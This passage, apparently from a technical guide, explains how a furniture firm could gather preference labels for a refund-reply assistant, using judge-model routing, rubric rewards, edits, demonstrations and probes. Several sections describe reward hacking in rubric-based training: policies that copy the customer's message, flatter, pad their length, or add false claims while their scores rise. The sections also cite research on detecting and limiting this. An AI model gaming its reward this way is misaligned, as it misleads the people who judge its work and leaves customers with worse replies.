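The firm could also divide the work by difficulty, which researchers call routing. Suppose the judge model is confident about 80% of refund pairs and matches the manager on 84% of those. On the other 20% it matches her only 54% of the time, so it is close to guessing. Overall it is right on 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 54% = 78% of pairs. If outsiders take over the doubtful fifth and are right 84% of the time, the total rises to 84%. These are the results for 3,000 pairs, with invented accuracies and the outsiders' earlier price of $65 an hour:

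| Who does the labelling | Human labels | Cost of people | Labels that match the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders label every pair, 84% right | 3,000 | $6,500 | 84% |
| Judge model labels every pair | 0 | $0 | 78% |
| Outsiders label the doubtful fifth, 84% right | 600 | $1,300 | 84% |
| Outsiders label the doubtful fifth, 65% right | 600 | $1,300 | 80% |

The last row may be the most realistic. Pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, and the Skywork researchers repeatedly found pairs that were ambiguous even to trained annotators. At 65% accuracy, the firm would pay $1,300 to gain 2 percentage points. It might do better to give the doubtful pairs to the manager, whose considered choices are correct by definition. She could judge all of them in the 20 hours she has set aside for 600 training comparisons.

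The firm should not keep the judge model's verdicts on the doubtful pairs. A label that is right 54% of the time carries only 0.005 bits of information, so the firm loses almost nothing by discarding it. But if most of the doubtful pairs concern one kind of complaint, such as damage the customer may have caused, the reward model would learn very little about that kind until a person judged some of those pairs.

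Routing depends on knowing when the model is likely to be wrong. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, developed a system that looks for confident mistakes as well as doubtful cases:

1. The policy answers each question eight times, and the system counts how many of the final answers agree.
2. The system pairs a reply that gives the most common answer with one that gives the rarest, and provisionally labels the common one as better.
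3. If few of the eight answers agreed, the pair may go to an oracle, meaning a trusted labeller. The oracle confirms the label or reverses it.
4. Even if most of them agreed, the system sends some pairs to the oracle. It picks the questions least like those where the oracle has already confirmed the policy's answer.
5. The policy trains on the oracle's labels and the remaining high-agreement pairs, then starts again. The system also has the policy write new questions modelled on ones it got right.

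Routing raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems from 23.5% to 43.6%, using 300 oracle labels in each of four rounds. The best method that trained only on oracle labels reached 39.4%. The methods finished within 1.3 points of one another on a model that began at 88.4%, where routing had little left to improve.

The fourth step found many mistakes. In the last round, 83% of the school mathematics pairs it selected had the wrong label, although the policy had been mostly consistent on them. A judge model's confidence is therefore not enough to decide which pairs people can skip.

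The paper's subtitle is *Co-Active LLM Preference Learning with Human-AI Synergy*, but the oracle in the main experiments was another language model, GPT-5, which also had the correct answers. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 did about as well without the answers, and concluded that powerful models can effectively replace people. That is reasonable for mathematics, but GPT-5 has no special knowledge of the manager's taste in refund replies. Refund replies also have no final answer to count, so the firm would need another sign of doubt, such as whether the judge model changes its choice when someone swaps the order of the two replies.

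An earlier project, *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), did use real human labels. Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict which mixture would produce the best reward model. Reward models trained on the mixtures it selected scored higher on a standard test than those trained on all-human or all-AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, which is another reason not to assume that the hardest cases should always go to people.

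Routing can also save computing. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system in which a reward model scores most replies during training and passes only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge model, which takes more computing to run. No people take part, but the firm could send the manager any pairs on which the judge model is also uncertain.

### A harder test: judging research proposals

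Summaries and school mathematics are easy subjects for a judge model, because the standards for a good summary are widely known and mathematics problems have definite answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a subject where experts themselves struggle to say what they want: which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. At first, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread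 the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgements that researchers were very confident about.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and gave them scores at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion, sometimes a different researcher for each proposal. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

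The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort, was the only model that improved consistently with more reasoning. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some and not others. The explanations suggest that this is because models often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The furniture firm should expect the same risk when it shows a judge model the manager's past choices.

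Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be 10 points too high or too low, so the test cannot rank models that score close together. But it shows that models that excel elsewhere can be nearly useless at predicting this kind of preference.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well change both sets of judgements. But the researchers' quick judgements agreed with one another far more often than the models agreed with them.

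The test measures whether models can predict what researchers prefer. A model could do badly on it and still be good at predicting which research will work. The complaints assistant needs to be good at predicting preferences, because the manager's preferences are the standard.

### Mistakes that more AI labels do not remove

Baig and colleagues looked for reasons behind the low scores and found errors that several models had in common. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. This consideration seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

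On the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding it raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right. If its overall 60% comes from the same setup, it got only about 4 of the 18 right. Guessing would get about 9 right, so a score that low suggests it consistently favoured the wrong quality.

Errors like these cause more damage than random ones. Suppose that when two refund replies differ mainly in length, the manager chooses the shorter one 60% of the time, but the judge model does so only 40% of the time. The firm would estimate the preference for short replies at 40%, give or take 10 points, after 100 AI labels, and at 40%, give or take 1 point, after 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate of the judge model's preference more precise, and the reward model learns that preference instead of the manager's.

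Xu and colleagues prove a result that shows how much depends on errors being random. They consider a policy trained on N human labels with no mistakes and another that also has M AI labels, a fraction ε of which are wrong at random. Measuring each policy's shortfall from the best possible one, they find:

shortfall with human labels alone / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

With four AI labels for each human label and 16% of the AI labels wrong, the right-hand side is 1.69, so adding the AI labels removes at least 41% of the shortfall. But the guarantee no longer applies if the wrong labels all favour longer replies, because the errors then aren't random.

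As with human labellers, asking several judge models to vote helps only where they make different mistakes. If they all misjudge the same pairs, their unanimous votes make the wrong labels look especially reliable. Using models from different companies may reduce these shared mistakes, but the *TASTE* results suggest that some will remain.

A related bias can go unnoticed in the evaluation. Afzali and colleagues scored most of their policies with a reward model from the Skywork project, whose training labels came partly from language models. If the small labeller and the Skywork model were both biased towards tidy formatting, for example, the policies would have scored well for it whether or not people liked the result.

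The firm can remove some of these biases before it collects any labels by showing the judge model each pair in both orders, averaging the two probabilities, and leaving out any information the manager would ignore. To find the others, it has to check pairs the judge model is confident about, because routing would otherwise keep them from people. The manager could spend the first five of her 20 hours on 150 randomly chosen pairs and the rest on pairs the judge model is unsure about. The judge model would be confident about roughly 120 of the random pairs and, at 84% accuracy, would disagree with her on about 19 of those.

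She should then read those 19 together. If they have nothing in common, the mistakes are probably close to random, and more AI labels will help average them out. If the judge model chose the longer reply in 15 of them, the firm should correct the judge's instructions or give it examples where the manager preferred the shorter reply. It should then test the judge on fresh pairs before letting it label thousands more.

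## Turning judgements into rubrics that a model can apply

When the judge model and the manager disagree about a refund reply, a single verdict gives little clue to what went wrong. The firm can learn more by giving the judge model a rubric and having it check each criterion separately. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say that a good rubric keeps its criteria separate and makes each one possible to check on its own. For a complaint about a scratched table, the manager's rubric and the marks for one draft reply might look like this:

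| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the customer's actual problem | 5 | Yes |
| Gives a date for the refund | 3 | No |
| Apologises only once | 1 | Yes |

The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria = (5 + 1) / 9 = 0.67

Dividing by the total puts a complaint with three criteria on the same scale as one with twelve. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several replies to one complaint from the policy and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

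Partial credit is useful for this kind of training. Suppose the firm scored a perfect reply 1 and anything else 0, and the policy wrote a perfect reply one time in ten. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that a group of eight replies would then contain no success 43% of the time. All eight would score 0, so the policy would learn nothing from that complaint. With a rubric, an imperfect reply that names the problem still scores higher than one that doesn't.

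### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write a rubric themselves, or a language model can draft one from a reference answer or from people's past choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) mostly used reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, and had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each, with 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why the full calculated dose would be unsafe.

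For training, they replaced the points with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. The first was a weighted sum over the criteria. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply one overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score produced better policies and needs no hand-set weights, but it doesn't show which criterion lowered a reply's score.

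Compared with asking the judge for a score without a rubric, using rubrics written for each prompt gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and of 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Using the same generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each one.

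A smaller experiment compared ways of writing the rubric. The policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and took a test on 1,000 others:

| What the policy learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
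| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. The comparison also favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench marks replies with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also did the marking in the main health test, which may have inflated the gains there.

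The weights made little difference. Rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, while rubrics with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. The manager should therefore spend her time finding missing criteria rather than deciding whether a date deserves 3 points or 4. She could write reference replies to a few dozen typical complaints, and a model could turn these into rubrics for her to correct.

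### Recovering criteria from comparisons

The firm already has hundreds of the manager's choices, and a model can draft criteria from those too. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed Constitutional AI by working back from people's choices to principles. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of replies and the person's choice, then proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
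2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. For every pair, it says which reply the principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong ones, and keeps the best.

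Findeis and colleagues recovered principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 unseen ones. The principles did not improve GPT-4o's predictions of ordinary human preferences, which its choices already mostly matched. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the worse reply counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles. This is encouraging for a manager with unusual taste, although reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have given about 73%. Learning from 324 comparisons instead of 65 brought no improvement.

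In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a rubric from only 70 human comparisons. Their system drafts criteria for each pair of responses, checks whether a judge model using them makes the same choice as the human, and rewrites them if it doesn't. It then selects criteria that overlap as little as possible, and stops when further comparisons add nothing new. This produced about 60 criteria under five headings. Using them, an 8-billion-parameter judge model scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons.

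The contrast between 70 and 26 million is less impressive than it sounds. The same judge scored 74.4% with no rubric and 78.9% with a general judging prompt written by people for another benchmark, so the 70 comparisons added 2 points over that prompt. With the principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the judge scored 79.7%, and a different reward model from the same family as the 78.2% one reached 86.5%. Seventy comparisons may be enough to bring out standards that the judge had already learned, but the test gives little evidence of how many it takes to teach a model one manager's taste.

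A criterion may separate replies well without predicting which one people prefer. Length is a typical example, since one reply is nearly always longer but the longer one may win only half the time. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps only the criteria on which the preferred reply usually scores higher. *CriterAlign* (2026) reports that scoring two pieces of code separately against a list of criteria, then comparing the totals, matched people's choices less than 50% of the time. A similar method that compared the two pieces directly on each criterion matched 61.8%. Refinements such as discarding criteria whose verdict changed when the pieces swapped places raised this to 66.3%. If the firm wants to predict the manager's choices, the judge should therefore see both replies at once.

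The firm should test recovered criteria on fresh pairs too. It could draft criteria from 400 of the manager's 600 refund comparisons and use the other 200 to decide which to keep. Suppose the model drafts 60 criteria, each relevant to 50 of those 200 pairs, and the firm keeps any that agree with her on at least 30 of the 50. A criterion unrelated to her choices would pass by luck about 10% of the time, so even if all 60 were unrelated, about six would survive. The firm can then use the separate set of 300 test pairs to check whether the finished rubric predicts her choices.

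### Testing expert criteria in training

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard built a rubric from experts' judgements and used it to train a model that rewrites users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the search found an answer, and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping names and dates (0.25), adding specific terms (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores agreed with expert grades they had held back.

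They then trained the same model with different rewards, leaving everything else unchanged. These are the shares of questions for which the search put an answer among its top three results:

| Reward | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Graded automatic score | 71.9% |
| Graded automatic score and expert rubric | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over the pass-or-fail reward, which made searches worse than not rewriting the question at all. The gain over no rewriting is 2 points. That gain seems real, because two judge models that never saw the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, and changing the rubric's share of the reward between 15% and 45% made almost no difference. However, the test used everyday questions from a public dataset, and the experts' knowledge should matter more on the financial documents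 that Vanguard had in mind.

### Introducing criteria one at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried adding criteria gradually while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. Every 100 steps they introduced a new criterion, such as plot coherence, and gave it half the total weight, splitting the other half equally among the earlier criteria. They also changed the scoring so that the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compared each story with the others in its group on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

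Testing the two changes separately gave these win rates against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 choosing between stories:

| | Each story scored alone | Stories compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| One new criterion at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on stories came from comparing them in pairs, while most of the gain on health questions, whose criteria are easier to check, came from adding criteria gradually. The full method raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, against 8.3% for the *Rubrics as Rewards* method and 13.4% for gradual criteria with ordinary scoring. The order in which criteria are added seems unimportant, since models trained with three random orders won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of story comparisons. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, but they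 did not compare them with stories from the other training methods.

A side experiment in the paper helps explain why a fixed rubric causes problems. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a single criterion, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

If a rubric gives 5 points for naming the customer's problem, a complaints assistant could earn them by copying the customer's whole message into its opening sentence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as typical exploits of this kind. A sign of such exploits is that the rubric score keeps rising while the manager, comparing old and new replies without the rubric, sees no improvement.

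Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, blame the use of the same criteria at every step. If opening with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" once, it will probably do so on every prompt, and training reinforces the habit each time. To prevent this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same shortened list for all replies to one prompt. A stronger judge model that was not used in training scored the results on new questions. In the later part of training, the average score on science questions was 57.4% with half the criteria left out and 50.4% with all of them. On medical questions, the averages were 30.1% and 28.2%, respectively.

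Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5% around step 200, so stopping training then would have helped more. The firm should probably save its model at regular intervals and have the manager compare the versions before trying anything more elaborate.

A weighted sum also lets a reply make up for a serious failure by passing easy checks, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. A reply that never mentions the scratched table but gives a refund date and apologises once still gets 4/9, or 0.44. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by setting the reward to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. Training with their system, which also includes other safeguards, beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7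 points on average across 15 tests of questions about images.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes the less drastic remedy of mapping which criteria depend on others. For example, a reply shouldn't earn points for explaining a refund date clearly if the date is wrong.

### Criteria that count twice

Suppose the manager adds "sounds friendly", "shows sympathy" and "uses warm language" to her rubric, each worth 3 points. The total rises from 9 points to 18, and warmth now makes up half the score. Naming the problem falls from 56% of the score to 28%, although she never decided it was less important.

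Criteria that nearly always pass or fail together may be redundant. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria meant to be separate had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests they measured only two or three things. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing each criterion in turn to test for redundancy. A criterion is redundant if removing it changes only the points and the rubric still checks everything it did before. The guide warns against removing a criterion merely because it depends on another. For example, a reply can pass "gives a date" but fail "the date is correct".

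Developers disagree about how to handle near-duplicate criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has a model write criteria from several points of view, deletes only exact copies, because similar criteria from different viewpoints may signal something important. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, gives each category a fixed share of the score, so adding criteria to a category doesn't increase its share. Fixed shares seem better for the furniture firm, because the manager can decide once how much warmth should count and then list as many examples of it as she likes.

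Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group similar criteria and drop each group together, so the habit is rewarded only 50% of the time. They report a further improvement on new questions.

### Criteria the judge misreads

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy earned points that it didn't deserve. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits near the start of training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, all three rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

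A language model sorted more than 53,000 of these mistakes into three types of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things. For example, it might pass "apologises and gives a date" because of the apology alone.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply had only implied, such as a refund when the reply said "we'll put this right".
- In 29%, it accepted something related but less exact, such as a general remark about delivery damage in place of the scratched table leg.

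The proportions were almost the same for both judges, so a better judge makes fewer mistakes of every type. The firm can prevent many of the first type by splitting compound criteria. For facts such as dates, Yu and colleagues have a model copy the relevant detail from the reply and a program compare it with the right answer. The model isn't given the right answer, so it can't supply a date that the reply left out. To find the remaining mistakes, the manager can check a sample of the points that the assistant has only recently begun to earn, since training is teaching it to get these.

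### Qualities that nobody wrote down

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse replies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the better judge against its starting model. Strong judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. The same models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't, so the disagreement can't come from using different judges. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. No people took part in this comparison.

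The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing what a good refund reply should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be long-winded, evasive or wrong. Longer answers get more points, and as training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

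Adding penalties that a model wrote in advance made no difference in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the score was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard to guess which mistakes a policy will make. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model writes new criteria during training, once mistakes have appeared. It compares pairs of current replies and adds criteria for differences that the existing rubric misses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

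The manager can do the same by hand. After the first round of training, she could compare 50 of the assistant's new refund replies with its old ones, without looking at the rubric. If she often prefers the old reply because the new one runs to five paragraphs, she should add a criterion for length before the next round. For disputed refunds, some of what she dislikes will still be hard to name, so the firm could take the rubric's score and the score from a reward model trained on her comparisons, put them on the same scale, and average them. It could then use her 300 test pairs to check whether the average predicts her choices better than the reward model does alone.

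## Getting more from a few demonstrations, edits and written corrections

When the manager prefers an old refund reply to a new one, her choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show what was wrong with the new reply. If she instead deletes the second apology, or writes "you've already said sorry, so tell her when the money will arrive", the firm learns what was wrong and how to fix it.

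By a rough calculation, one small edit can hold as much information as 17 perfect comparisons between two replies. Suppose someone changes one word in a 100-word reply to a customer and picks the new word from 1,000 plausible ones. That is a choice among 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 possible edits, which gives up to about 17 bits, while a perfect comparison gives at most one. Some of that information concerns only this customer, so a model can't apply all of it to other replies. Even so, edits and comments suit a person or small team who sets out to teach a model, but not customers who happen to complain about a reply.

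### Comments that a model turns into better replies

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used written comments to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. They call the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF):

1. The model writes a summary, and a person describes its most important fault.
2. A language model reads the summary and the comment, then writes five revisions.
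3. The same language model judges which revision deals with the comment best.
4. Developers fine-tune the summariser on the chosen revisions. They can then collect comments on its new summaries and repeat the process.

After training on 5,000 comments, the model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 31% of the time. Training on 5,000 human-written summaries instead gave 29%, a difference too small to show which method is better. Data collection, which included comparisons as well, and human evaluation cost $40,000 in total.

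The comments produced only part of the improvement. People preferred the model's revision to the original summary 59% of the time when the model saw no comment, 64% when it saw one, and 69% when the best of five such revisions was chosen. Only 57% of the chosen revisions fixed the main fault. Models have since become much better at following comments, but the manager should still read each revision before the firm trains on it.

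The wording of the comments matters too. With only 100 comments from crowd workers, ILF did worse than an existing instruction-following model. In an earlier experiment, ILF beat that model with 100 comments from the researchers, perhaps because the researchers often specified what the revision should include. A comment such as "Give the date when the refund will arrive" is probably more useful than "too vague".

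Combining comments with comparisons worked better than using either alone. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. People preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 51% of the time.

Newer work has extended written feedback to behaviour with several separate qualities. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trained models on simulated social conversations, where a character might reach a deal but give away a secret. As with rubrics, a single merged score can hide this failure. Training on written feedback beat training on the merged score on most measures, especially minor ones such as keeping secrets.

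### Turning a few demonstrations into many comparisons

The manager may find it easier to write a good reply than to explain what is wrong with a bad one. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, assume that a person's own text is better than anything the model writes. Their method, DITTO, can then create comparisons without asking anyone to compare:

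1. Developers briefly fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations, usually fewer than ten.
2. The model writes several drafts in answer to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Each demonstration counts as better than each of those drafts. Seven demonstrations with ten drafts each give 70 comparisons.
4. Developers train the model on the comparisons with DPO, have it write new drafts and repeat.

About 70% of the training pairs compare a demonstration with a current draft, and 20% compare one with an older draft. The other 10% treat a later draft as better than an earlier one, which helps stop the model from merely memorising the demonstrations.

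The 70 comparisons contain no more human judgement than the seven demonstrations, but they help because imitation only makes the demonstrated words more likely, while comparisons also make the model's habitual phrases less likely. This is useful if the assistant keeps writing "I hope this message finds you well" to customers.

Sixteen people tested DITTO on their own emails. Each provided four examples, often by heavily editing GPT-4's drafts, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, and ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples won 56%. GPT-4 won 52% with the examples in its prompt and 47% with instructions the person had written. Many participants were doctoral students who were used to writing prompts, so inexperience doesn't explain why their instructions did no better than their examples. GPT-4 is now an old model, so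 a firm should test a current one with examples in its prompt before paying for fine-tuning.

Shaikh and colleagues also had one person compare 500 pairs of drafts. Training on these comparisons never matched DITTO with four demonstrations, even when the drafts came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The result comes from one person and 20 test pairs, but it makes sense, because a model learns little from someone's choice between two poor drafts.

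The benefit of extra demonstrations falls quickly. Compared with a single demonstration, three improved the win rate by 12% and seven by 15%. Such narrow training also has side effects. Some DITTO models refused to write computer programs, saying they had no idea how. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by storing what the model had learned in a small set of add-on parameters, which they switched off for other tasks. The furniture firm could likewise switch them off for everything except refund replies.

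### Learning from edits

An edited reply can serve as a demonstration, but what the person changed is also informative. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use the changes to build up written descriptions of what someone wants. They call the general approach PRELUDE and their particular method CIPHER:

1. The person edits a draft.
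2. A language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The system stores the description along with a numerical representation of the task.
4. For a new task, it finds the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

The model doesn't need retraining, and the manager can read the descriptions and correct any that are wrong. In the main test, GPT-4 played a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of document. Over 200 tasks, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Giving the model the user's true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER still failed to capture much of what the user wanted in summaries.

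*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) adds a check on the description. A model uses the description to write its own version of a text the person wrote, compares the two and revises the description to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the texts match, the description stops changing or it reaches a set limit.

With enough edits, developers can also retrain the model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited reply is a demonstration, the edited reply and the draft form a comparison, and the amount of editing is a score. They prove that the best choice depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If γ is the smallest chance that a person turns a draft into the ideal reply, then:

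distance of edited replies from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of the drafts from the ideal

With γ at 0.3, edited replies could still be 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model that imitates them may stop well short of what the person wants, however many edits it trains on. Learning from comparisons between drafts and edits avoids this limit because even a partial edit is better than the draft, at least under the paper's assumptions about how people edit.

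The experiments used 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, all from simulated users. Some users fixed everything they disliked, and others fixed only some of it each time. These are the average amounts of editing that new replies needed after training, as a share of their length:

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
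|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Partial edits made imitation almost useless for summaries, as the theory predicts. When the edits were thorough, training on comparisons alone made the summaries worse than no training, perhaps because the trained models tended to repeat themselves. Combining imitation and comparisons worked far better for summaries but not for emails. Misra and colleagues also tried training all three versions and gradually favouring whichever needed the least editing. This never gave the best result, but it avoided the worst results. The manager can make each edit thorough, even though she won't produce thousands of them.

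### Letting the model ask the questions

Edits only cover cases that have already come up. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people about what they wanted, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They tried three kinds of question, which might look like this for refunds:

- **A made-up case:** "A customer scratched her table while unpacking it. Would you offer a partial refund?"
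- **A yes-or-no question:** "Should the assistant offer a repair before it offers money?"
- **An open question:** "What makes a refusal seem fair to you?"

The experiments involved 388 people, who each spent five minutes being interviewed, labelling examples or writing a description of their preferences. GPT-4 then used this information to predict their decisions on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than the labels or descriptions. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised points they hadn't considered. But all the decisions were yes-or-no, such as whether someone may steal a loaf of bread in given circumstances. Interviews may therefore uncover the manager's refund policy better than her sense of tone.

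Later work has tried to improve the questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains the interviewer to avoid questions that yield nothing useful, though it was tested only on simulated conversations. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a simple interview prompt that the firm could borrow. The model offers easy choices, such as a scale from 1 to 5, then writes a profile that gives the evidence for each preference and leaves out anything the person doesn't feel strongly about.

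### Spreading a few labels to thousands of pairs

The firm may have thousands of pairs of replies that the manager has no time to judge. In August 2026, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, described a way to label them from a few hundred of her choices. It uses activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text:

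1. A person labels up to 500 pairs.
2. A language model processes each reply, and developers record its activations at the last token, in layers near the middle of the network.
3. Developers train a linear probe, a simple formula that gives each activation a weight, to distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones.
4. The probe scores both replies in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as better.
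5. Developers train the policy on the probe's labels.

The activations can contain information that the model fails to use when it acts as a judge. On one noisy dataset of conversations, models of five sizes did no better than chance when asked which reply was better. The probe was right 57% to 62% of the time, nearly as often as human labellers agreed with one another (63%).

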